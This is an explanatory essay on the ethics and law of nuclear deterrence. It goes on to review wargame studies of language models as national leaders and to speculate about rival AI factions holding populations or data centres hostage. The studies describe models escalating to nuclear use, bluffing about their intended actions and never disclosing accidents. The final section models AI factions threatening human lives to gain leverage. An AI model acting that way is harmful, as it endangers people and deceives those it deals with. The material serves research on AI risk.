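The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey looked for a way to deter an enemy without intending to kill civilians. He relied on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing foreseen but unintended harm can be permissible if the good achieved is great enough. Under his plan, the United States would aim only at military targets. Attacks on them would still kill so many people nearby that the prospect should deter an enemy.

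Ramsey thought that if that was not enough, simply having the weapons would be a threat, because an enemy could never be sure that the Americans would spare its cities. As a last resort, he thought, the Americans could pretend to be willing to destroy cities.

Walzer admired Ramsey's attempt to justify deterrence by treating civilian deaths as collateral, but didn't believe it worked. A bomber pilot who attacks a factory would be glad to learn that the workers had gone home, but Ramsey's planner would have a problem if everyone near the missile bases moved away, because the threat depends on their deaths. Sagan makes the same point about the law in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), arguing that damage is not really collateral if a government uses it to deter.

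Ramsey could answer that only the threat depends on the danger to civilians, and that a commander who had to carry out the attack would be content if they all survived. That differs from bombing a city to kill the people in it, but it would not excuse a planner who chose a larger bomb than the target required because more deaths would be more frightening.

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez defended the full moral argument against threatening civilians. They argued that a society practices deterrence publicly and collectively. Leaders propose to kill civilians in certain circumstances, voters support the proposal and officers prepare to carry it out, so a president's private reservations don't change what everyone else is taking part in.

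They also denied that anyone could justify deterrence as the lesser evil, because they thought there was no common scale for comparing a nuclear war with the loss of freedom under Soviet rule. They concluded that the West should give up its nuclear deterrent immediately, even if the Soviet Union kept its own. They accepted that Soviet domination might well follow.

The position of Finnis, Boyle and Grisez is unusually consistent. The British philosopher Barrie Paskins also thought deterrence immoral, but wanted to abandon it gradually, and compared deterrence to an affair with a mistress who might kill herself if it ended suddenly. McMahan replied that Paskins would never let a government withdraw gradually from a policy of actually destroying cities. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez avoid that difficulty, but only by denying that we can weigh such outcomes. Their denial is hard to believe when one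 outcome might be the death of most of humanity and the other an oppressive government that could eventually fall.

### Babies on bumpers

These arguments concern what is wrong with making the threat. They do not settle whether the threat wrongs the civilians it targets while they remain unharmed.

Ramsey imagined a holiday weekend on which nobody died on American roads because every driver had found a baby tied to the front bumper. He thought it would be wrong to regulate traffic this way, even if it worked perfectly, because it would use the babies as a mere means of controlling the drivers.

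Walzer thought the comparison misleading. The babies would be helpless captives and probably traumatised for life. They would be more like the French civilians whom German officers forced to ride on military trains in the Franco-Prussian War to deter saboteurs. People under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, go to work, bring up children and mostly forget about the missiles. Walzer called them "hostages who lead normal lives". Because deterrence does not injure or confine them, he didn't think it directly violated their rights.

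Walzer considered it immoral to deter nuclear war by threatening civilians. He compared this to police trying to prevent murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends. Even if the murders stopped, he wrote, we would not admire the officers who had promised to carry out the threat. He thought their readiness to kill was itself wrong.

Others have looked for harm that deterrence already does. The psychologist Erich Fromm claimed in 1960 that living under constant threat would make people callous and hostile, but Walzer knew of no evidence for this. McMahan counts as victims people whom the threat damages psychologically and people who go without because governments spend the money on weapons, but he thinks the main victims are those who would die if deterrence failed.

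A better objection to Walzer may be that nuclear deterrence wrongs civilians by putting their lives at risk without their consent. Someone who fires a gun over a crowd wrongs the people in it for the same reason, even if he hits nobody. If the chance of nuclear war is between 0.1 and 1 per cent a year, and a war would kill half the people in a large city, each resident's yearly risk of being killed is between one in 2,000 and one in 200. That is roughly four to forty times an American's risk of dying in a road accident.

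Whether deterrence wrongs those residents also depends on what would happen without it. If American missiles prevented a war that would have killed Soviet citizens, they may have made those citizens safer. But without nuclear weapons, the United States could not have destroyed Leningrad, and the city's residents had no say in whether to accept that risk.

Shue (1985), in *Conflicting Conceptions of Deterrence*, rejects Kavka's later suggestion that Soviet civilians were partly responsible for their government and so partly liable to being threatened. He argues that hardly any of them had influence over the dictatorship, and that most were women and children with no power at all. If responsibility came from having a vote, American adults would be more liable than Soviet adults, and children would not be liable in either country.

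### Emergency, and a comparison of risks

Walzer condemned deterrence but didn't ask governments to give it up at once. Earlier in his book he had argued that Britain was justified in bombing German cities while a Nazi victory seemed close, because such a victory would have been an exceptional evil. He called this situation a supreme emergency. A country that cannot answer a nuclear threat is at the mercy of anyone willing to make one, so he concluded that nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency "a permanent condition". In his view, governments could threaten cities for now, but they had to look for alternatives and even take risks to reach them.

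Part of Walzer's defence was that "we threaten evil in order not to do it". McMahan found this absurd, because a country without nuclear weapons could not use them. Walzer's argument makes more sense if the evil is nuclear war in general, but it still stretches the idea of an emergency, which normally excuses people because it is brief. If the emergency lasts for decades, governments may get used to the exception and stop looking for a way out. In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, Bass tested supreme emergency and five other justifications for acquiring nuclear weapons and found most of them badly flawed. He found the case for keeping many existing arsenals badly flawed too.

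In "Missiles and Morals" (1982), the American philosopher Douglas Lackey argued that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not, because he expected this to cause fewer deaths than keeping them. Disarming might make a Soviet nuclear attack more likely, but the attack would be one-sided and probably limited, since the Soviet Union would have no American missiles to destroy. A two-sided war would kill far more people.

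On one of his estimates, a two-sided war would be about fifteen times as bad. Let d be the chance of such a war under deterrence and u the chance of a one-sided attack after disarmament. Deterrence then causes fewer expected deaths only if

d < u/15.

If disarming created a 15 per cent chance of attack, deterrence would have to keep the chance of a two-sided war below 1 per cent. Lackey didn't believe deterrence made war that much less likely.

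The answer depends on the probabilities of nuclear war and Soviet domination, which nobody knows. It also depends on what counts as a loss, because the comparison changes if Soviet domination was likely and would itself have been a disaster. McMahan (1986) describes a possible reply, that someone who would rather live under Soviet rule than die might accept a greater chance of domination in return for a smaller chance of nuclear war. A defender of deterrence could respond that when the probabilities are so uncertain, a government should minimize the overall chance of disaster, even if that makes the worst disaster slightly more likely.

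According to Sterba, Lackey later compared disarmament with strategies of victory and of détente (relaxed relations). Lackey's strongest point, which holds despite the doubts about his numbers, is that making nuclear attacks less common is not enough to justify deterrence if the attacks that still happen are much worse.

### Countries at peace

A nuclear war may also kill people in countries that have no part in the quarrel, because fallout and changes in the climate cross borders. These people are noncombatants on any view, since even someone who holds Soviet citizens partly responsible for Soviet policy cannot hold Brazilians responsible for it.

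Brazilians are not hostages in Schelling's sense, because their government can do nothing to make a war between two other countries less deadly for them, and neither of those countries threatens them to influence Brazil.

Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* how many people would starve if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. The figures below are for the second year after a war and assume that countries stop trading food.

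| War | Smoke in the upper atmosphere | Killed directly | Starved |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | about 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | about 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | about 5.3 billion |

The United States and Russia together have fewer than 500 million people, so about nine in ten of those who starved in the largest war would be from other countries.

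The amount of smoke is the most disputed number. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a fire after one explosion and found that much less soot would rise high enough to stay in the air for years. Some of Xia's co-authors replied that the simulated area had far less to burn than the center of an Indian or Pakistani city. The historical evidence is ambiguous, since Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not.

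The famine estimates also leave out much of what people might do to survive, such as planting hardier crops, although the collapse of fuel and fertiliser supplies could increase the deaths. The totals are therefore very uncertain, but even if the smallest estimate were ten times too high, a war between India and Pakistan would starve about 25 million people, roughly as many as it killed directly.

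The wrongful-intention argument does not cover famine deaths in countries outside the war, because no government intends to starve people in Brazil, for example. The rule of proportionality does cover them, and it applies to attacks on military targets as well as cities. A president who aimed only at missile silos and kept civilian deaths in Russia low would still have to count the people in Africa whom smoke from the fires might kill.

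Planners sometimes target countries that are not fighting. The first unified American war plan called for striking China whether or not China was at war. Sagan describes a secret exercise under President Obama in which Russia fired one nuclear missile at a NATO base in the Baltics. Some officials chose to respond against Russian forces with conventional weapons, while others chose to fire nuclear weapons at military targets in Belarus, which had not taken part in the simulated attack.

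### The bishops, Wohlstetter and the popes

In May 1983 the American Catholic bishops published *The Challenge of Peace*, a letter that brought these arguments to a wide public. They ruled out nuclear attacks on cities, even in retaliation, and any first use of nuclear weapons. They also condemned attacks on military targets that would kill a disproportionate number of civilians. American officials had assured them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians "as such", but the bishops did not think this was enough.

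The bishops still did not ask the United States to disarm alone. In 1982 Pope John Paul II had said that deterrence might be acceptable as a step towards disarmament, and the bishops gave it a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" on the same basis. McMahan pointed out that they would never have given conditional acceptance to burning cities. They evidently thought the intention was less wrong than the act, although their reasoning hardly allowed for that distinction.

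Albert Wohlstetter answered the bishops' letter in *Commentary* that June. According to Crisis Magazine, he argued that the bishops had left America with a deterrent it could have but never use. An enemy would recognise the bluff, which would make war more likely. If war came, the inaccurate weapons America still had would fall on Soviet cities.

Wohlstetter wanted weapons accurate enough to hit military targets and spare the people nearby. He noted that the total power of the American arsenal had been falling for about twenty years as accuracy improved. With further progress, conventional explosives might replace nuclear ones for some purposes. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who was much less hawkish, reached a similar conclusion but wanted the weapons to be entirely conventional.

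Shue mocked this as a plan to build "the most moral offensive nuclear weapons that money can buy". The evidence at the time supported him. In 1975 the Pentagon had estimated that attacks on American missile silos alone would kill millions of people.

Wohlstetter's answer is better now than it was in 1983 because, as Sagan points out, the United States has a far more accurate bomb whose explosive power can be set to a small fraction of that of the Hiroshima bomb. Payne agrees with Wohlstetter that a threat to military targets is both more moral and more believable than a threat to cities. But weapons that can destroy missiles without killing many civilians also make an enemy fear a first strike. They could let a government fight more justly but also make war more likely. Sagan accepts that risk because he thinks enemies increasingly doubt threats against cities. That judgement about foreign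 leaders is as uncertain as Lackey's probabilities.

Later popes moved away from John Paul II's conditional acceptance of deterrence in 1982. In 2006 Benedict XVI called it a fallacy that governments could rely on nuclear weapons for security. Francis said in 2017 that both the threat to use nuclear weapons and their possession deserved firm condemnation, and in Hiroshima two years later he called possession immoral. Leo XIV wrote in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2026 that nuclear deterrence rests on fear and domination by force. The popes had decided that John Paul II's condition no longer held, because the nuclear powers were keeping deterrence as a permanent policy.

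### What the law forbids

International law bans most of what the just war tradition condemns. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on civilians, including reprisals for an enemy's crimes. It also forbids threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians. A nuclear power could reply that the main purpose of its threat is to deter a government, though the threat works partly because the prospect of a nuclear attack is terrifying.

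The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and insisted during the Cold War that its new rules did not cover nuclear weapons. Britain and France said much the same when they joined. Russia and China are also parties, but Sagan doubts that their war plans comply.

In 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it was ever legal to threaten or use nuclear weapons. In a non-binding advisory opinion in July 1996, the court found that threatening or using them would generally break the law of war, but it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote carried it. Three judges voted against it because they thought nuclear weapons were illegal in every case.

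The exception closely resembles Walzer's supreme emergency. The court also accepted a legal counterpart to the claim about intentions. If a use of force would be illegal, declaring a readiness to use it is an illegal threat. This rule applies to what a government declares, whatever it privately intends, so a president who was only bluffing might escape the moral argument but would still be making an illegal threat. The judges did not rule on the policy of deterrence itself.

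In "The Rule of Law and the Role of Strategy in U.S. Nuclear Doctrine" (2021), Sagan and the lawyer Allen Weiner began from the American government's statement that its nuclear plans follow the law of armed conflict. They argued that this law prohibits a deterrent based on destroying cities, and also prohibits attacking civilians in retaliation for attacks on American civilians. Attacks on military targets may be legal if the civilian deaths are not excessive. In their view, officers should use conventional weapons where those would work, and otherwise the smallest nuclear weapon that would. They considered political leaders lawful targets only if they command the armed forces or take a direct part in the fighting.

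Some American strategists maintain that a country whose civilians are attacked may attack the enemy's civilians in reprisal, to make the enemy stop. Sagan wants the government to rule this out in a single sentence. He points out that few people thought North Vietnam's torture of American prisoners entitled the United States to torture North Vietnamese ones. The comparison is persuasive about justice but less so about deterrence, because torturing prisoners would probably not have saved anyone, whereas the threat of reprisal is meant to prevent the first attack.

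The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in January 2021, bans its members from having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. More than 70 countries have joined, but the treaty does not bind non-members, which include every nuclear power. At their third meeting, in New York in March 2025, the members rejected nuclear deterrence as a danger to everyone's security, including their own. They scheduled the treaty's first review conference to open on 30 November 2026.

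Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty legally requires members, including five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. The treaty's latest review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran refused to accept a passage that criticized it.

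Negotiators had already weakened the disarmament section. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, the fourth revision still mentioned the duty to disarm and the prohibition treaty, but it no longer included language on the urgency of disarmament, promises not to use nuclear weapons first, or a successor to New START. Negotiators also removed the statement that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) indefinitely does not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. IPS (2026) reported that delegations repeatedly praised the NPT as a cornerstone but rarely acknowledged the prohibition treaty.

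## How language models behave as leaders in simulated nuclear crises

A threat against cities works only if it makes the leader who receives it more cautious. Since 2024, researchers have tested how large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, react to such threats when they play national leaders in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

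Kenneth Payne's much more detailed study, *AI Arms and Influence*, followed in February 2026. Payne teaches strategy at King's College London and is not the Keith Payne who opposes threatening cities. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against one another. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the study had not been peer reviewed.

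### The rules of the game

Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional countries that resembled the superpowers around 1960. Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta had 347 warheads, a much larger army and a leader who liked taking risks.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both players moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a number, up to 1,000 for the all-out attack, but the models saw only the descriptions.

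When a player chose a nuclear option, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more violent one. Only that player knew the change was an accident.

After each turn, territory shifted towards the player who had acted more violently. A player who got far enough ahead won immediately.

### Threats against cities and attacks on them

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, and that 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level of escalation. A game that a model played against itself counts twice.

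| Model | Nuclear signalling or beyond | Nuclear strike or beyond | Threat to cities or beyond | All-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95 per cent figure for nuclear use may be too high, because it counts every option numbered 450 or above, including two that only threaten a strategic attack. The study mentions three occasions when a player made such a threat and neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. If these were in separate games and neither side used one later, the correct figure would be 17 games out of 21, or 81 per cent. The university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for nuclear threats, not nuclear use.

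All three models were far more willing to threaten cities than to destroy them. Claude threatened them in nine of its 14 games but never carried out the threat. It wrote that threatening a strategic strike "demonstrates our resolve without actually using strategic weapons". GPT-5.2 described its strikes as limited to military targets. Gemini explicitly threatened the other country's population centres.

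Three games included an all-out attack, but only one was deliberate. Gemini launched it on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions said that whichever side struck first would probably survive. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the second, but accidents introduced by the program turned both into attacks on cities.

This is fairly close to Schelling's advice to keep cities as hostages during a war, but the list of options partly explains it. The list included several nuclear strikes on military targets but no way to destroy a single city, so a player who wanted to attack cities had to start an all-out war. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes other simulations in which models usually kept nuclear use limited and did not go straight to attacking cities.

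### What changed when there was a deadline

Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the player holding more territory won.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in only one of six games and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

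GPT-5.2's earlier restraint made its nuclear attacks more effective. In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces, just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models, partly by keeping its word when little was at stake and then escalating well beyond what it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. It lost four of its six games with deadlines.

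However, the scenarios with deadlines also described more desperate situations. One set of instructions said that failing to act first meant "certain destruction" and that success required nuclear action. Another said that defeat would end the country's independence, so "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, but he mentions that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the program did not enforce the deadline. That supports his interpretation, but a proper test would run every crisis with and without a deadline.

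### Failed threats and missing concessions

Payne concludes that threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. He counted 285 conditional threats. After 77 of them, or 27 per cent, the opponent chose a less violent action on the next turn. Opponents backed down less often after a move at or above the level of a nuclear strike, in 18 per cent of cases by one of his counts and 14 per cent by another.

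The count of conditional threats supports a weaker conclusion, that threats rarely made an opponent step back. The other 73 per cent includes cases where the opponent continued at the same level, which can mean that deterrence worked. Suppose Beta warns that it will answer any nuclear strike in kind, and Alpha continues its ground offensive without using nuclear weapons. The warning may have worked, but it is counted as a failure. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 threats and often did not follow through, so the figure mostly reflects how opponents responded to a player whose threats they had reason to doubt.

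The study also found that believable threats did not always make the players careful. Two copies of Claude that found each other credible used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible but played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These were single games with different stories, so they are weak evidence about credibility in general.

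No model chose any of the eight options for yielding, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest choice the models made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time. Khrushchev, by contrast, took his missiles out of Cuba in exchange for American promises.

Payne suggests that training may make concessions harder for models than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The instructions encouraged the second view, and one scenario warned that looking weak would make allies switch sides. The scoring also punished restraint, because the less violent player lost territory.

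Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions mentioned the possibility. Opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression. The United States and Russia keep crisis channels open to avoid this kind of mistake.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI published a broader test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models standalone multiple-choice questions instead of having them play a long game. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.

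Experts wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 in which a nuclear power had to decide how far to escalate. The rest dealt with arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, or whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. The questions had no right answers, so the scores describe only what the models tended to choose.

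In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Averaged over all the models, the share of nuclear threats or use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since real countries have different nuclear policies. Sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the share significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage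 points.

Restraint in the escalation scenarios did not carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in those scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Almost every model advised almost every country against building nuclear weapons.

The benchmark seems to contradict the earlier study, in which nearly every game reached the level of a nuclear strike. Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of decisions. The two players in a game together made about 31 decisions on average. Excluding final turns, Payne counted 28 moves at or above the level of a nuclear strike, less than 5 per cent of roughly 616 decisions. If each decision independently carried that risk, about three-quarters of games would still include at least one such move.

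### Payne's defence of the method

The Cold War setting may have led the models to imitate what they had read about nuclear strategy. Payne replies that models learn from human writing, so it makes sense to give them a situation they can recognise. Each model also played both countries, and the same instructions produced three very different styles of play. He argues that if the setting had determined the results, the models would have behaved more alike, and probably more like the cautious leaders of the real Cold War.

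This answer accounts well for the differences between the models but less well for what they had in common. All three readily used tactical nuclear weapons and refused to make concessions, as one would expect if the shared rules pushed them to do so.

He also defends treating the models' written reasoning as evidence, because each model had to write its assessment and forecast before choosing an action and so could not write them afterwards to fit the choice. But he admits that without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it.

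AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that governments will not hand nuclear decisions to machines. Payne agrees that nobody is proposing this, but he expects AI to influence the advice leaders receive. He sees the games as an inexpensive way to explore crises that nobody could safely stage, and points out that Schelling also worked from invented examples.

### How much the results depend on the game

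*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a similar experiment that at first had a much calmer result. AI players ran two nuclear powers with a border dispute, set their own goals and could propose any move. They avoided war, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the experimenters told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

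*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) had attributed escalation to the models' training text, which contains far more about coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect that the goals set by the game cause it instead, but they ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot tell which explanation is right. Both may be right, since a model could have learned aggressive ideas that it uses only when the game rewards them.

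Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. A threat to destroy cities was numbered 850 but counted as only 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Against an opponent making an all-out conventional effort, numbered 100, the gap between the two sides' scores was 250 before the first nuclear strike and 750 afterwards. Territory shifted in proportion to this gap, so using one nuclear weapon could roughly triple the territory gained by threatening cities.

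The game is an even poorer test of mutual vulnerability. It ended as soon as a player won enough territory, so the loser could not retaliate. The score tracked territory and military strength but not deaths. Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?* that the models showed little horror at nuclear war, despite reminders of how devastating it would be. But the citizens were fictional, and a player could lose them without losing the game. The models were also playing human leaders, so their choices are weak evidence of what AI systems with their own goals would value.

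Even the language of the instructions can affect how often models recommend a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent had nine models play a country with nuclear weapons against one without them. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

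People also take more risks in wargames than they would in a real crisis, and replacing a human player with a model does not remove that problem. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have replaced the ones he tested. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform military plans or policy without a safety case that outsiders can check. He would use such games to look for faults in AI systems that might advise decision-makers. The unreported accidents and GPT-5.2's sudden change under a deadline are useful for that purpose, but neither can show how a real leader would respond to a threat against cities.

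## Whether rival AI systems could hold human populations as hostages in a stable balance

The language models in those simulated crises played human leaders, but AI systems might one day confront each other on their own behalf. An AI faction is an AI system, or several acting together, whose goals conflict with those of another. Suppose two factions could each kill enormous numbers of people, perhaps by launching nuclear weapons, releasing engineered diseases or cutting off cities' electricity and water. Each might then leave the other alone for fear of what would happen to people.

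This scenario is hypothetical, since nobody has shown that any AI system controls weapons that could hold a population hostage or wants to protect a population. Most published work on AI and deterrence concerns governments competing to build AI. The four cases below and the unsourced comparisons with nuclear deterrence are inferences from Schelling's conditions. Hostages are useful only if the holder can harm them, the other side cares about them, the harm depends on what that side does, and giving in keeps them safe.

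### Who would care about the people

Suppose one faction threatens to kill 10 million people. The table shows what each faction would lose if it went ahead.

| What the factions value | Loss to the faction under threat | Loss to the faction that carries out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Each protects a different population | 10 million lives | None |
| Only one cares about people | 10 million lives if it is the caring one, otherwise none | None if it is the indifferent one |
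| Neither cares, but both need human labour | The work those people did | The same, if it relied on them too |
| Both care about all people | 10 million lives | 10 million lives |

Two AI factions that each protect a different population come closest to Schelling's exchange of hostages. One might have grown out of an American defence project and still protect Americans, while the other protects people in China. Each could kill the people its rival protects without harming the people it protects itself, so both populations would be hostages in the full sense. Neither faction would protect the people of Brazil, so neither could gain anything by threatening them, and neither would have a reason to spare them if they were in the way.

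The exchange of hostages also depends on weapons that harm one population and not the other. A warhead aimed at a city mostly does that, but an engineered virus might spread around the world within weeks, so a faction that released one could kill the people it meant to protect.

If only one faction cares about people, hostage-taking works in one direction. The indifferent faction can threaten any city on earth. Its rival can't deter it by threatening people, and has to threaten its computers or something else it values instead. The caring faction would also do well to hide how much it cares, just as a ruler can gain by seeming not to care about his people.

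If an AI system cares about people, its rivals have a reason to threaten those people. Designers could remove that reason by building a system that doesn't care about people, but such a system would have no reason of its own to keep them alive.

Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), considers surrogate goals as a possible way to limit the harm from conflict between AI systems. Designers would give a system an extra goal that matters to nobody, such as keeping a worthless object intact, and make it respond to threats against the object exactly as it would to threats against people. A rival that wanted concessions could then threaten the object, and would destroy only that if bargaining failed. This would work only if the rival believed that the system really did respond this way and had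 no other reason to prefer harming people.

An AI faction that doesn't care about people may still need them to mine metals, run power stations and build chips. It would then protect the people it could not easily replace. If it depended on 2 million such workers, a rival could gain leverage by threatening them, but not by threatening the other eight billion people. Even the workers would make poor hostages, because a rival could threaten similar damage by targeting their factories, which can't be evacuated. Two factions might also depend on the same workers. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so two factions that needed those chips would both lose if either killed the engineers there.

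This protection lasts only as long as the factions need human labour. Each robot that replaces a worker reduces what a faction would lose if that worker died, so people could become less safe even if neither faction grew more hostile.

Both factions might care about everyone and still be enemies, perhaps because they disagree about how people should live or which of them should be in charge. A threat to kill 10 million people would alarm the rival, but the faction that made it would lose just as much by carrying it out, like a father who threatens to hurt his own child to win an argument with the child's mother. If the faction gave each life its full weight, it would carry out the threat only for something worth more than 10 million lives. Its rival would know this and might ignore the threat.

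A faction could still hold people hostage through the risk of an accident. If defying it carried even a 1 per cent risk of a disaster that killed 10 million people, the expected loss would be 100,000 lives, enough to deter a rival from attacking for anything it valued less. In Schelling's example, a driver made the same kind of threat by speeding up to frighten an armed hitchhiker. As with governments, the faction that cared less about the deaths would probably win most such contests.

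### Threatening computers instead

People are useful hostages only when a rival cares about them, but almost any AI faction would value computers. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes the theory that a very capable AI system would seek energy, computing power and money to achieve its goals. If the theory is right, a faction could threaten a rival's data centres without knowing what the rival ultimately wanted.

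Destroying an AI faction's data centres would punish it and also remove much of its ability to think and fight, whereas destroying Detroit would hardly have weakened American nuclear forces. Countervalue and counterforce targeting would therefore be almost the same for AI factions. A faction that can carry out such a threat may be able to disarm its rival by striking first, and the rival would know this. In Schelling's account, a weapon that could hurt only people gave its owner no such reason to strike first. By the same reasoning, a balance in which two factions threatened each other's populations might be more stable than one in which they threatened each other's computers, though its failure would be far worse for people.

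The factions could avoid some of this danger by exposing things they value but don't fight with, such as money or a store of scientific records. A king who sent his young son to a rival's court did much the same, since losing the boy would not have weakened the king's army.

Governments might also threaten each other's computers to deter attempts at dominance through AI. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed such an arrangement between states, chiefly the United States and China, and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one government came close to building superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field) and might use it to dominate the other, the other would sabotage the project. It could start with covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Each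 government would expect this and hold back from such a project.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) takes its name from mutual assured destruction, but *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that it relies mainly on preventive sabotage rather than retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, also want data centres in rural areas, where an attack would not kill civilians. Their balance would try to protect the populations that Schelling's needs to leave exposed.

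### Whether sabotage could deter a government

Sabotage would probably delay an AI project without stopping it, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the development of superhuman AI. Developers who discover that someone has tampered with a system's training can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to destroy Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that the essay describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects and kept going.

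If sabotage set a project back six months every year, the project would take twice as long but still finish. A government that expected to dominate the world afterwards might accept the delay. MIRI argues that a rival would have to threaten broader attacks to deter such a government, which would turn MAIM back into deterrence by punishment and make war much more likely.

Governments would also need to know when to act. Hendrycks suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. He expected this research to take months and to be visible enough to disrupt. MIRI replies that it might move too fast to disrupt, and that a country could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. AI Frontiers adds that counting chips and data centres can miss progress from better methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had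 needed much less money and hardware than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it surprised them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect MAIM to slow progress at most temporarily. They expect chips and methods to improve until a dangerous project no longer needs a data centre large enough for an enemy to find. Meanwhile, governments will protect large projects better against spies and hackers. If missiles become the only way to stop a project, a government might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there.

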